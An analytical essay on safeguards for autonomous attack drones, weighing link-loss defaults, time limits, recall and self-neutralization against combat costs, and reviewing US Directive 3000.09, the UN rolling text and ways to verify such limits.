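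The weapon's crew may also bypass the monitor. A drone crew that bypasses a geofence puts other people at risk, unlike F-16 pilots who switch off Auto GCAS, who mainly risk their own lives. Auto GCAS records data about every automatic recovery, and commanders could use a similar log of blocked attacks to see which limits their crews have the strongest reason to bypass.

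## What these safeguards cost in combat

Crews are most tempted to bypass a safeguard when it keeps stopping attacks they want to make. A rule to abort whenever the link fails is likely to create this temptation, because enemies often jam links.

Suppose an army launches 100 drones, the enemy jams the links of 60, and half of the drones that attack hit their targets. If the jammed drones can finish an attack alone as well as with an operator, 50 drones still hit. If they abort when they lose contact, only 40 attack and 20 hit, so the army would need to launch 250 drones instead of 100 to get 50 hits.

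### When continuing is worth it

This comparison leaves out what the operator might have done with a working link. Let *s* be the chance that the drone succeeds without contact, *V* the value of destroying the target, *q* the chance that an operator would have stopped the attack, and *H* the harm of not stopping it. Continuing is worth

*s* × *V* − *q* × *H*.

Aborting is worth roughly zero, minus the price of the drone if it cannot return. A one-way drone is lost whether it aborts or continues, so its price does not affect the choice, and continuing is better whenever *sV* is greater than *qH*.

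Say the target is worth 100 points, an attack that an operator would have stopped does 1,000 points of harm, and the drone succeeds half the time. Continuing then breaks even when *q* is 5 per cent. The values of *q* below are invented, but the order is realistic:

| Situation when contact fails | *q* | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds from a howitzer in an empty field | 0.5% | +45 |
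| Half a minute from a lorry on a shared road | 5% | 0 |
| Still searching, two hours after the last contact | 20% | −150 |

The jamming rate does not appear in the formula, so it does not affect which choice is better when a drone loses contact. It does affect the total loss from choosing wrongly. If 1,000 drones attack howitzers like the first one and 600 lose contact, aborting by default loses 600 × 45 = 27,000 points, or the value of 270 howitzers. If only 100 lose contact, it loses 4,500. In the third situation, continuing is the worse choice, and it would lose 90,000 points if 600 drones lost contact.

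The choice of default depends heavily on *H*. An officer who puts it at 200 points instead of 1,000 would let the drone continue until *q* reached 25 per cent. Two officers who agree on every fact about the drone and the enemy could therefore still want opposite defaults.

### An enemy who knows the default

The share of links the enemy jams, here 60 per cent, would change with what the drones do when they lose contact. If they abort, each jammed link saves the defender half a target on average, so more jammers are worth buying. If they finish the attack alone, jamming the link saves nothing, and the defender would do better to buy guns or jam satellite navigation. An army that uses drones that continue, and counts how often it loses contact with them, will therefore underestimate how many fewer targets it would hit if its drones aborted by default.

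*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" whose unit exploits one such default. Some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. "We start jamming it, and it turns back," he said. When the unit stops jamming, the drone comes forward again, and the unit can repeat this until the drone runs out of fuel. A drone could avoid this by flying home for good after losing contact a second time, but then two short bursts of jamming would be enough to end its mission.

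A default that varies with location can also be exploited. If drones abort near houses and continue over open fields, the enemy can protect its guns by parking them near houses, which puts the residents in more danger.

### What jamming has cost in Ukraine

Few published figures separate jamming from other causes of loss and also explain who did the counting. The best comes from Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive quadcopters that a pilot steers through video goggles. He kept statistics on the team's sorties:

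| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Downed by enemy jamming | 31% |
| Downed by Ukrainian jamming without warning | about 3% |
| Failed because of interference from another drone | at least 3% |

The remaining sorties failed for other reasons, such as dead batteries, pilot error and warheads that did not explode. This is one team's record, and Jajcay does not give the number of sorties. The drones used unencrypted analogue radio, and commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where enemy jammers were almost certainly on, so a better-equipped or more cautious unit would have lost fewer. But the table leaves out requests that the team refused because of weather, technical faults or interference. Including those lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 per cent.

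These drones could not continue on their own. In every 100 sorties, enemy jamming brought down 31 drones, and 43 of the other 69 hit their targets, or 62 per cent. If the 31 had been able to finish without a pilot and had hit at the same rate, they would have added about 19 hits, for a total of about 62. The real gain might be smaller, because an enemy is likely to jam most heavily around targets that it also defends in other ways.

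CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports a much bigger effect. It finds that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting a large effect. A strike within a "reasonable radius" can count as a success, and part of the gain comes from removing pilot error. The estimate is therefore weak evidence for how many attacks jamming alone prevents.

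Units that jam drones report stopping large numbers of them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days* reports that Ukraine's 413th Regiment stopped 646 FPV drones and 50 larger Molniya drones. That is about 37 a day, but calculating a loss rate would also require the number of drones that got through. 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), which the corps posted on the armed forces' day for electronic-warfare specialists, claims "up to 95%", which may describe the corps' best day, and does not explain how the drones were counted.

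Recent figures for long-range drones combine losses from jamming with losses from guns, missiles and interceptors. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* reports that the hit rate of the Iranian-designed one-way drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities was about 2 to 3 per cent in January and February 2025 and 17 per cent in December, or 28 per cent excluding decoys. Ukraine has to launch 100 to 150 long-range drones for ten to get through, according to Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025), which reports on work by RUSI, a London defence institute. An older estimate, apparently from late 2024, isolates jamming and puts the share of Russian drones "lost" to electronic warfare at 45 per cent. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW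 increased to 45%* attributes it to the Institute for the Study of War.

Drones that need no link have since made jamming less effective. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on electronic warfare, says that two jamming "domes" over Kyiv block Shaheds that rely on GPS or radio, but that autonomous ones still strike the city. Ukraine uses the same approach with drones that fly 30 to 200 kilometres and home in on their targets semi-autonomously. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, finds these drones much more resistant to jamming and cites analysts' assessment of 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. It is unclear how many drones those strikes took.

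### The price of a cable

*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones, which need no radio link, now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and the rest may use fibre-optic drones much less.

According to Jajcay, a fibre-optic drone with ten kilometres of cable costs about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. If the fibre-optic drone hits 62 per cent of the time, it is cheaper per hit only when the radio-controlled drone's success rate is below 31 per cent. His team's radio-controlled drones had a success rate of 43 per cent, so they were still cheaper per hit.

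Over longer distances, the cable accounts for most of the drone's price. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool has risen from around $300 to around $2,500, while a whole radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Adding the spool makes the drone about eight times as expensive. If the radio model could fly that far, it would be cheaper per hit until its success rate fell to 8 per cent. This comparison leaves out the harm an operator prevents by calling off a bad attack.

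Besides adding weight, the cable slows the drone. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* describes how fibre-optic drones had to fly slowly in the overgrown parts of Russia's Kursk region, where Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns.

### Weight, reach and routes

Other safeguards have similar drawbacks on a smaller scale. An FPV drone carries at most about 1.5 kilograms of explosive. If a separate monitor, its battery and a second warhead lock weighed 150 grams together, they would take up a tenth of that capacity. If they raised the cost of a sortie from $500 to $600, an army could afford only five drones with the money that would otherwise buy six.

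Extra parts can also fail. Jajcay found that a quarter of his team's drones had faults that kept them on the ground, and that in about 10 per cent of sorties the drone reached the target but the warhead did not explode. If a new lock wrongly blocked the warhead once in 50 attacks, the team would lose about one of the 43 hits it makes in every 100 sorties and leave another dud on the ground.

A drone that must be able to return needs half its flying range for the way back. With two hours of battery at 100 kilometres per hour, and half an hour set aside for searching, a drone can reach a target 150 kilometres away if it flies one way, but only 75 kilometres away if it has to return. A geofence shortens this reach further when it forces its own side's drones to detour. The officer in charge of the jammer near the Belarusian border showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps on which Russian drones began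 to make similar detours around his position once the jammer was active.

Fences can also make routes easier to guess. One of Molloy's interviewees stressed that planners of long-range attacks must find "a safe corridor for the drone to fly through". If fences close off every town and neutral border, fewer corridors remain, and an enemy with a map can work out where to put its guns. The enemy may also find the boundary stored in a captured drone.

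The main drawback of time limits on mines is that the mines expire too soon. To block a road for ten days with Gator mines set to 48 hours, an air force has to lay five minefields, one after another, and its aircraft risk being shot down each time. An enemy who knows the setting may wait two days. The 15-day setting avoids this, but it may keep friendly troops off the road when they need it.

### What the user gets back

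Some of these safeguards have military benefits as well as drawbacks. Once a minefield has expired, friendly troops can cross it without spending hours clearing a lane, but only if they trust the timers, and many American officers after the Gulf War did not. A two-hour search limit lets a commander send infantry into the area in the third hour with less risk that friendly drones will attack them.

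Soldiers already use jamming as a crude way to stop drones. According to Jajcay, Ukrainian infantry with portable jammers switched them on whenever they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was. His team lost some drones this way, but the jamming gave the infantry some protection against a friendly pilot's mistake. A drone that continues after losing contact removes that protection, so it needs another way to avoid attacking its own side.

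Drones that destroy themselves or erase their software also leave the enemy less to use. CSIS finds that an opponent can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encrypting the onboard AI software slows copying considerably. Self-destruction would protect the hardware too, but it adds an explosive device that the crew has to handle.

Trust may matter more than any of these. Michael Horowitz, whose former Pentagon office rewrote the American directive on autonomy in weapons, argues that reviewing such weapons can increase "trust and confidence among warfighters" and so make the weapons more effective in use (Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). For example, if safeguards cut a drone's success rate from 50 to 40 per cent but commanders were willing to use it on 90 occasions out of 100 instead of 60, it would hit 36 targets instead of 30. Horowitz offers no data on how much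 reviews change commanders' behaviour, and commanders under pressure may use whatever they have, as Jajcay's did when they ordered flights into jamming.

### The case for continuing and the case for stopping

The strongest military argument for letting a weapon continue its attack after losing its link is that there may be no link to rely on in a major war. Horowitz writes of preparing for "potential combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications". He compares autonomous weapons with air-to-air missiles that already find their own targets after launch. In his example, a commander authorizes the use of force, an operator launches a missile with AI-enabled targeting, and "there is no ability to overrule the missile after launch." On this view, people have already exercised their judgement before launch, and the missile differs from today's only in that its seeker is "now smarter".

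In the model's terms, this argument is convincing when *q* is small. An air-to-air missile is in flight for a minute or two, usually over an area where pilots expect to meet enemy aircraft, so an operator would rarely have a reason to call it off. Horowitz himself treats ground combat as harder. He expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight because it could meet so many kinds of circumstances and targets. A drone that searches a road for hours is more like the tank than the missile.

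The strongest military argument for weapons that stop unless ordered to continue is that commanders can act sooner on uncertain information. The US Air Force adopted Positive Control for this reason, so that its bombers could take off before anybody had confirmed an enemy attack. A force whose weapons continue by default has to be surer before it launches them, and may lose the chance while it waits.

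Ukraine's army has as much reason as any to want weapons that continue their mission after losing their link, but it still keeps people in charge of choosing targets. In early 2025 CSIS found that decisions to attack "remain squarely in the human domain" and that operators could override autonomous functions. The stated reason was to keep ethical and strategic judgements with people. Operators need a link to override a weapon, so this policy is hardest to maintain where jamming makes autonomy most useful.

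### When the machines are faster than the leaders

The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, has an automatic mode for attacks with more threats than a person can track. Suppose two forces both have weapons that shoot back within ten seconds. If their leaders need ten minutes to find out what is happening and agree to stop, the weapons can exchange 60 shots before then.

A one-hour time limit would not affect that exchange, but a cap on the number of attacks would, because weapons that fire faster reach the cap sooner. If two weapons that respond to each other's fire could each fire only five times, they would stop after 100 seconds. The same cap would be dangerous on a defensive weapon like the Phalanx, because a sixth missile might sink the ship. Caps therefore suit attack drones better than defensive weapons.

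Time limits matter more for weapons that search. When leaders order a halt and the recall fails, the time left on each weapon's limit determines how long it can keep attacking. Suppose an army has been launching 100 autonomous drones an hour all day. Each finds something to attack after four hours of searching on average, and the enemy shoots none down. At the order to halt, launches stop, but the drones already in the air carry on:

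| Time limit | Drones still searching | Attacks after the order, no recall | Attacks if recall reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 47 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 hour | 88 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 hours | 157 | 36 | 4 |
| 9 hours | 358 | 263 | 26 |

Doubling a short limit almost quadruples the number of attacks after the order, because about twice as many drones are in the air and each has about twice as much time left. The last column assumes that the recall misses drones at random. If one jammer blocks the recall for all of them, the second-to-last column applies.

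One hundred launches an hour is plausible. Molloy reports that Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, or about 270 an hour, though most had human pilots. The United States plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 to speed up its adoption of such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The side under attack can help end the attack by switching off its jammers, which may be blocking the order to recall the drones. But if the attacker is only pretending to halt the attack, the defender has given up part of its defence. The two sides could agree before a crisis not to jam one frequency reserved for recall orders, although each would have to trust the other not to use it to guide attacks.

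### A limit the opponent cannot see

Suppose one side announces at noon that it has stopped launching drones and that all its drones will stop attacking by 14:00. At 13:00 one of them destroys an enemy radar. The announcement may be true, because a two-hour limit allows that attack. But the attack would look the same if the government had set a nine-hour limit and lied to gain time.

The opponent therefore learns almost nothing in the period before 14:00, when it most needs to know. During that time it must decide whether to hold its fire while losing radars. If it shoots back, its own drones start attacking again, possibly with hours left on their time limits. The time limit still protects people by reducing the number of attacks, but it may not make the opponent more willing to wait.

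Physical limits reassure an opponent more than software limits do. If the opponent has examined wrecks and knows that the drones' batteries last 40 minutes, it doesn't have to rely on anyone's announcement. It can learn much less from a drone with nine hours of fuel and a two-hour timer, because the crew may be able to change the timer before every flight. Even an inspector who had read the software in peacetime would not know which setting the crew had loaded for a particular flight.

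Armies also have a reason to keep their drones' time limits secret during the fighting, because an enemy who knew them could stay under cover until the drones expired. That reason weakens once both sides agree to a ceasefire. But if a government reveals a limit only after the ceasefire begins, it can sound like an excuse for attacks the government still intends to make.

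## Rules that require limits, shutdown and self-neutralization

An opponent may be more likely to believe that a weapon has a time limit if the government adopted the limit as a published rule before the war began. The United States has had a rule about limits since 2012, but it sets no maximum time or area. At the UN, governments spent three years drafting a common text and still have not decided whether it will become law.

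### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 tells US Department of Defense forces how to develop, test and use weapons with autonomous functions. A weapon has to complete its engagements within a time frame and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it has to end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. A drone without a link cannot get that input, so it has to end the engagement when its time runs out.

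The Department of Defense issued the first version in 2012. The two texts differ on several points:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Finish within the intended time, or stop or ask an operator | Same |
| Area | No limit | Same rule as for time |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not choose new targets | No such clause |
| Deactivation | Clear procedures for operators | Same, plus the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways |
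| Waiver of senior review | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

The ban on choosing new targets after losing contact therefore comes from the 2012 text. The 2023 definition partly overlaps with it. Under that definition, a semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon with any mode meant to choose its own targets, such as a drone designed to search for new ones when its link fails, generally needs the senior review for autonomous weapons. But the 2023 definition depends on the designers' intent, whereas the 2012 clause set a requirement for the design itself. A drone that chose new targets because of a software bug would still count as semi-autonomous under the 2023 definition. Neither version forbids autonomous weapons from choosing new targets after losing contact.

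The directive does not define "engagement". If an engagement begins when the crew activates the drone, the time limit covers the whole search. If it begins when the drone detects a radar, the limit may cover only a 20-second dive, and the drone could search until its fuel ran out. The mention of a geographic area favours the first reading, since a single dive hardly needs a geographic limit.

Commanders also choose the limit themselves, so a commander who intends a nine-hour search over a whole province complies with this clause. In the ceasefire case, the commander's intention changed three hours after launch. The directive does not specify whether the drone must follow the old intention or the new one, and without a link it can follow only the old one.

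Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, but the directive sets no maximum delay. The department's AI principles, which the 2023 text incorporates, also require the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. This requirement doesn't clearly cover the drone in the ceasefire case, because the drone is doing what its crew told it to do. Only "operator-supervised" weapons must let a person end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, and the department can approve autonomous weapons outside this class.

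The 2023 text does not mention self-destruct or self-neutralization. A drone could therefore stop attacking on time and still come down with a live warhead, unless another safety standard prevented it.

### Reviews, waivers and updates

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. At the first review, officials check that the weapon is designed to stay within the intended time and area, and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

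Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment. The 2023 text extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles, so a supervised gun on a drone boat can now skip the review.

The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The weapon would still have to meet the limit on time and area, which also appears in a part of the directive that the waiver does not cover, and undergo the legal review, which a separate paragraph requires. But the three officials would not check that it had met either requirement. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the waiver one of several significant loopholes that the department carried over from the 2012 directive.

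The review's effect is hard to judge. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. An expert quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) thought the new text would give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they would know which criteria to satisfy. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

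The rules on software updates became more flexible in 2023. The 2012 text required developers to repeat earlier tests after every change to confirm that the safety features still worked (regression testing). It also required tests of every new operating state, such as "searching" or "link lost". The 2023 text leaves more of these testing decisions to the Pentagon's director of operational testing. Suppose a drone could previously go from "link lost" only to "returning", and an update lets it go back to "searching". Both states already existed, but the new transition between them is much more dangerous. Under the 2023 text, such a change "may require" a new test of the whole system.

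New algorithms or targets require a new senior review, as does a substantial change to a weapon's missions, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures. The list does not include search time, so an army could perhaps raise a weapon's search limit from two hours to nine without a new review if officials decided that the mission was still the same.

### The revision due in September 2026

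On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The memorandum also requires a yearly review, partly to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision, and therefore whether the limit on time and area still applies.

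A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host American bases (Gallego, 2026). Such a country might then close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to cause an accident, for example by spoofing a hastily fielded drone so that it hit a village near a base. Gallego asked how the department would prevent this and requested answers by 26 June. He had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

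The memorandum aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months and that the United States has to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, is less worried than Gallego about a revision because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect drones that work and don't attack their own side, but a weaker reason to expect good limits, because a crew would still consider a drone reliable if it kept hitting radars after a ceasefire.

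The directive's 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but permits autonomous weapons, which don't need a person to approve each attack. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop", but that phrase usually means that a person approves each attack.

The Senate's defence bill would write some of the Pentagon's testing rules into law, so the department could not revise them by itself, and would require it to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. A Senate panel has approved these provisions, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The article also reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI supplier that had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

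Analysts also disagree about what the revised rules should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. A time limit could then apply to the software as well as to each drone. Without one, a program that directs 100 drones and replaces each after two hours could continue an attack all day, even if every drone stayed within its own two-hour limit. Just Security argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

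Project teams also have to follow the new text, whatever it contains. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and decision-making tools. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The guidelines are in a memo and, unlike the directive, are not binding. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample out of more than 300. But the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Meanwhile, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the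 plan for the command is moving quickly.

### What the UN draft asked for

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the protocol on mines. A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft that it called the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists these measures among others:

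- States should limit or otherwise restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously.
- They should keep its operation within a defined perimeter.
- They should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- They should ensure that people can deactivate it "in a timely manner", "and/or" that it has a built-in means of self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

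These measures go further than the American directive by covering the number of attacks, which the directive does not mention separately, and what happens to the munition. The draft's definition is also clearer about weapons like the Harpy. It says that a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets by itself is autonomous even if an operator set the target parameters beforehand. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair added this sentence because some delegations feared that the word "identify" would narrow the definition.

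But all four measures begin with "should", while the draft's prohibitions are firmer. One of them forbids using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires in the circumstances. A government could breach that prohibition by releasing a drone for nine hours over a busy road, but a court would have to work out the permissible time for each case. Even the December wording had only provisional consensus, since the group had agreed that no part of the text would be final until all of it was.

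Every government in the group had to accept the final text, so any of them could insist on removing a paragraph. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions before the last session. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP put the number of countries at 128, in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It is unclear whether the measures on duration, area and deactivation remained in the final text.

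Türkiye is among the governments that want the text to require little. In another United Nations transcript, its delegate says that references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

### Two more years of talks

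In August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to begin negotiating on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The conference instead told the expert group to draw up an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide whether it is binding only after it is drafted.

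The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". He has a point, because the group now has a mandate to write an instrument and can take up the December measures again even if September's report left them out. But the consensus rule has not changed, so any government that opposes a binding text can still block one in 2028.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the result. Three days before the conference ended, it had called on states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. This phrase is no easier to test than "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the American directive. An inspector could more easily check the specific limits the ICRC wants on targets, area, duration and scale.

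In 2023 the United States launched a weaker commitment, the Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which dozens of other states have endorsed. Under it, states should adopt safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. This wording closely follows the Pentagon's AI principle and, like it, does not cover a drone that is still working as intended after a ceasefire. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no limit on search time or area.

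### What "timely" and "and/or" allow

A ten-minute shutdown might be timely when a truce begins, but it would be useless when a bus stops beside the target. One way to define "timely" is by the chance that the weapon attacks again before the order takes effect. If a searching drone finds something to attack after an average time *m*, and targets turn up at random, the chance of another attack during a delay *d* is

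1 − e^(−*d*/*m*).

If a drone takes four hours on average to attack, a ten-minute delay in shutting it down gives a 4 per cent chance of an attack. With 100 drones in the air, that means about four attacks. To reduce that to one, the shutdown would have to take no more than about two and a half minutes. A rule would therefore have to account for the number of weapons in flight.

The words "and/or" matter even more. A state can comply with the December measure by providing either a way to deactivate the weapon or a mechanism that ends its life. Since a flat battery counts as self-deactivation, a government could argue that an ordinary battery-powered drone already complies, whatever its endurance. The table applies the wording to four versions of the drone in the ceasefire case, assuming that the enemy is jamming all radio links:

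| Design | Complies with the shutdown measure? | Attacks can continue after the truce for |
|---|---|---|
| No link, battery lasts nine hours | Arguably | Up to six hours |
| Abort link, no time limit | Yes, if the link is quick enough | Up to six hours |
| Two-hour timer and self-destruct | Yes | No time, as the drone is already gone |
| Ten-minute renewed permission | Probably | About ten minutes |

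The draft's separate measure on duration ought to rule out some nine-hour searches, but it contains no number either.

Replacing "and/or" with "and" would require both a working way to stop the weapon and an expiry mechanism that works without a communications link. The state could still choose among self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralization, which is sensible because the least harmful option depends on where the weapon comes down. The mine protocol and the exemption in the cluster-munition treaty already combine two mechanisms similarly.

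The "or" does have a reasonable purpose. A missile like Brimstone searches for targets for only seconds, so a radio link for stopping it would add cost and rarely help. Drafters could exempt weapons whose whole flight is shorter than the time an operator needs to notice a mistake and send an order. The exemption would not cover a drone that circles for hours.

### A standard needs a number

The mine protocol limits how many mines may fail to self-destruct by a set deadline. Neither the December draft nor the directive sets such a figure for autonomous weapons. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that weapons will keep to their limits and requires risks to be at "acceptable levels", but it leaves officials to decide what these terms mean.

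Nobody could set a comparable figure for good judgement, because people disagree about which attacks are wrongful, but expiry is easier to measure. A rule could require that no more than one weapon in 1,000 can still attack a minute after its time limit. Testers could check this without targets, by seeing whether the warhead lock closes on time. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row, which is expensive for a large drone but feasible for a timer and lock on a test bench.

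A success rate for recall would also have to specify the level of jamming. A link might deliver 99.9 per cent of orders on a test range without jamming and 40 per cent near the front, and a manufacturer would naturally quote the test-range figure. A recall standard should therefore come with an expiry standard that applies when no signal gets through.

Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 may be too high for cheap weapons that, like bomblets, are used in large numbers. If an army launched 200,000 autonomous drones a month, roughly the number of drones Ukraine uses, 200 of them would fail to expire on time. Most would soon run out of power, but those with long endurance could still attack.

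A numerical standard can also create false confidence. Makers of mines and bomblets reported low failure rates from controlled trials, but the weapons failed more often in Kuwait and Lebanon. A published figure at least lets outsiders compare it with the wreckage found after use.

### Checking a limit that an update can remove

The December draft does not provide for inspections. It encourages states to exchange information about their legal reviews voluntarily and leaves investigations to each state's own authorities. If governments agreed to inspections, an inspector would need to check which software is in the weapon, what limit the crew has set and whether either could change after the inspector leaves.

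The software is the easiest to check. The inspector examines an approved version of the program and calculates its hash, a short code that changes completely if anybody alters a single character. Any drone whose memory gives the same hash has the same program. The inspector should read the memory chip directly, because altered software could report the expected hash. The drone could also contain hidden chips, so somebody has to open the case and trace the wires to the warhead.

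An army will not want to show an inspector how its drones recognise targets. A separate monitor also helps here, because the inspector could examine only the monitor's short program and the lock it controls. The army would still have to show that the mission computer has no other way to fire the warhead.

The inspector doesn't need to examine every drone. If a fraction *f* of a large stockpile has altered software, the chance of finding at least one altered drone in a random sample of *n* is

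1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

A sample of 29 gives a 95 per cent chance of catching an army that has altered a tenth of its drones. If the army has altered only 1 per cent, the sample has to be 299.

Arms inspectors have long counted missiles and bombers, which take months or years to build. An army can alter software much faster. If an update takes five minutes per drone, 20 technicians can remove a software limit from 1,000 drones in just over four hours. If the limit were in a chip that nobody can rewrite, they would have to replace the chip. At an hour per drone, that would take 50 hours, and inspectors who visit once a month would still miss it.

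A limit on fuel or battery capacity is harder to remove, and an inspector can check it by picking a drone at random and flying it until it stops. An army could still build larger batteries in secret, but it would have to make, store and fit thousands of them. But a small battery also shortens every flight, including those over open sea, where a long search would endanger few civilians.

A cryptographic commitment could help verify the time limit that a crew sets before a particular flight, which no peacetime inspection can reveal. Before the launch, the army combines the limit with a long random number, calculates the hash and gives it to a neutral state. The hash does not reveal the limit, because the random number prevents an enemy from trying all 540 whole-minute limits up to nine hours and finding the right one almost instantly. If a ceasefire begins, the army discloses the limit and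 the random number, and anybody can recalculate the hash to confirm that the army chose that limit before the ceasefire.

In the earlier example of the radar destroyed an hour after a government announced a halt, this would let the government prove that it had registered a two-hour limit in advance and had not invented it as an excuse. The government still could not prove that the crew had loaded the same limit into the drone. A signed log recovered from the wreck might prove that, if the monitor had stored the limit in it before launch.

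An enemy can examine many wrecked drones to check for limits, and the drones' owner does not choose which ones. If 30 wrecks all contain a working limit, and they are typical of the whole force, the share of drones without one is probably below 10 per cent. But armies encrypt their drones' software to prevent copying, and this could also prevent an enemy from checking the limits. Keeping the target-recognition software secret but leaving the monitor and its log readable would mostly solve this problem, although an enemy could then read the time limits of captured drones while the fighting continued.
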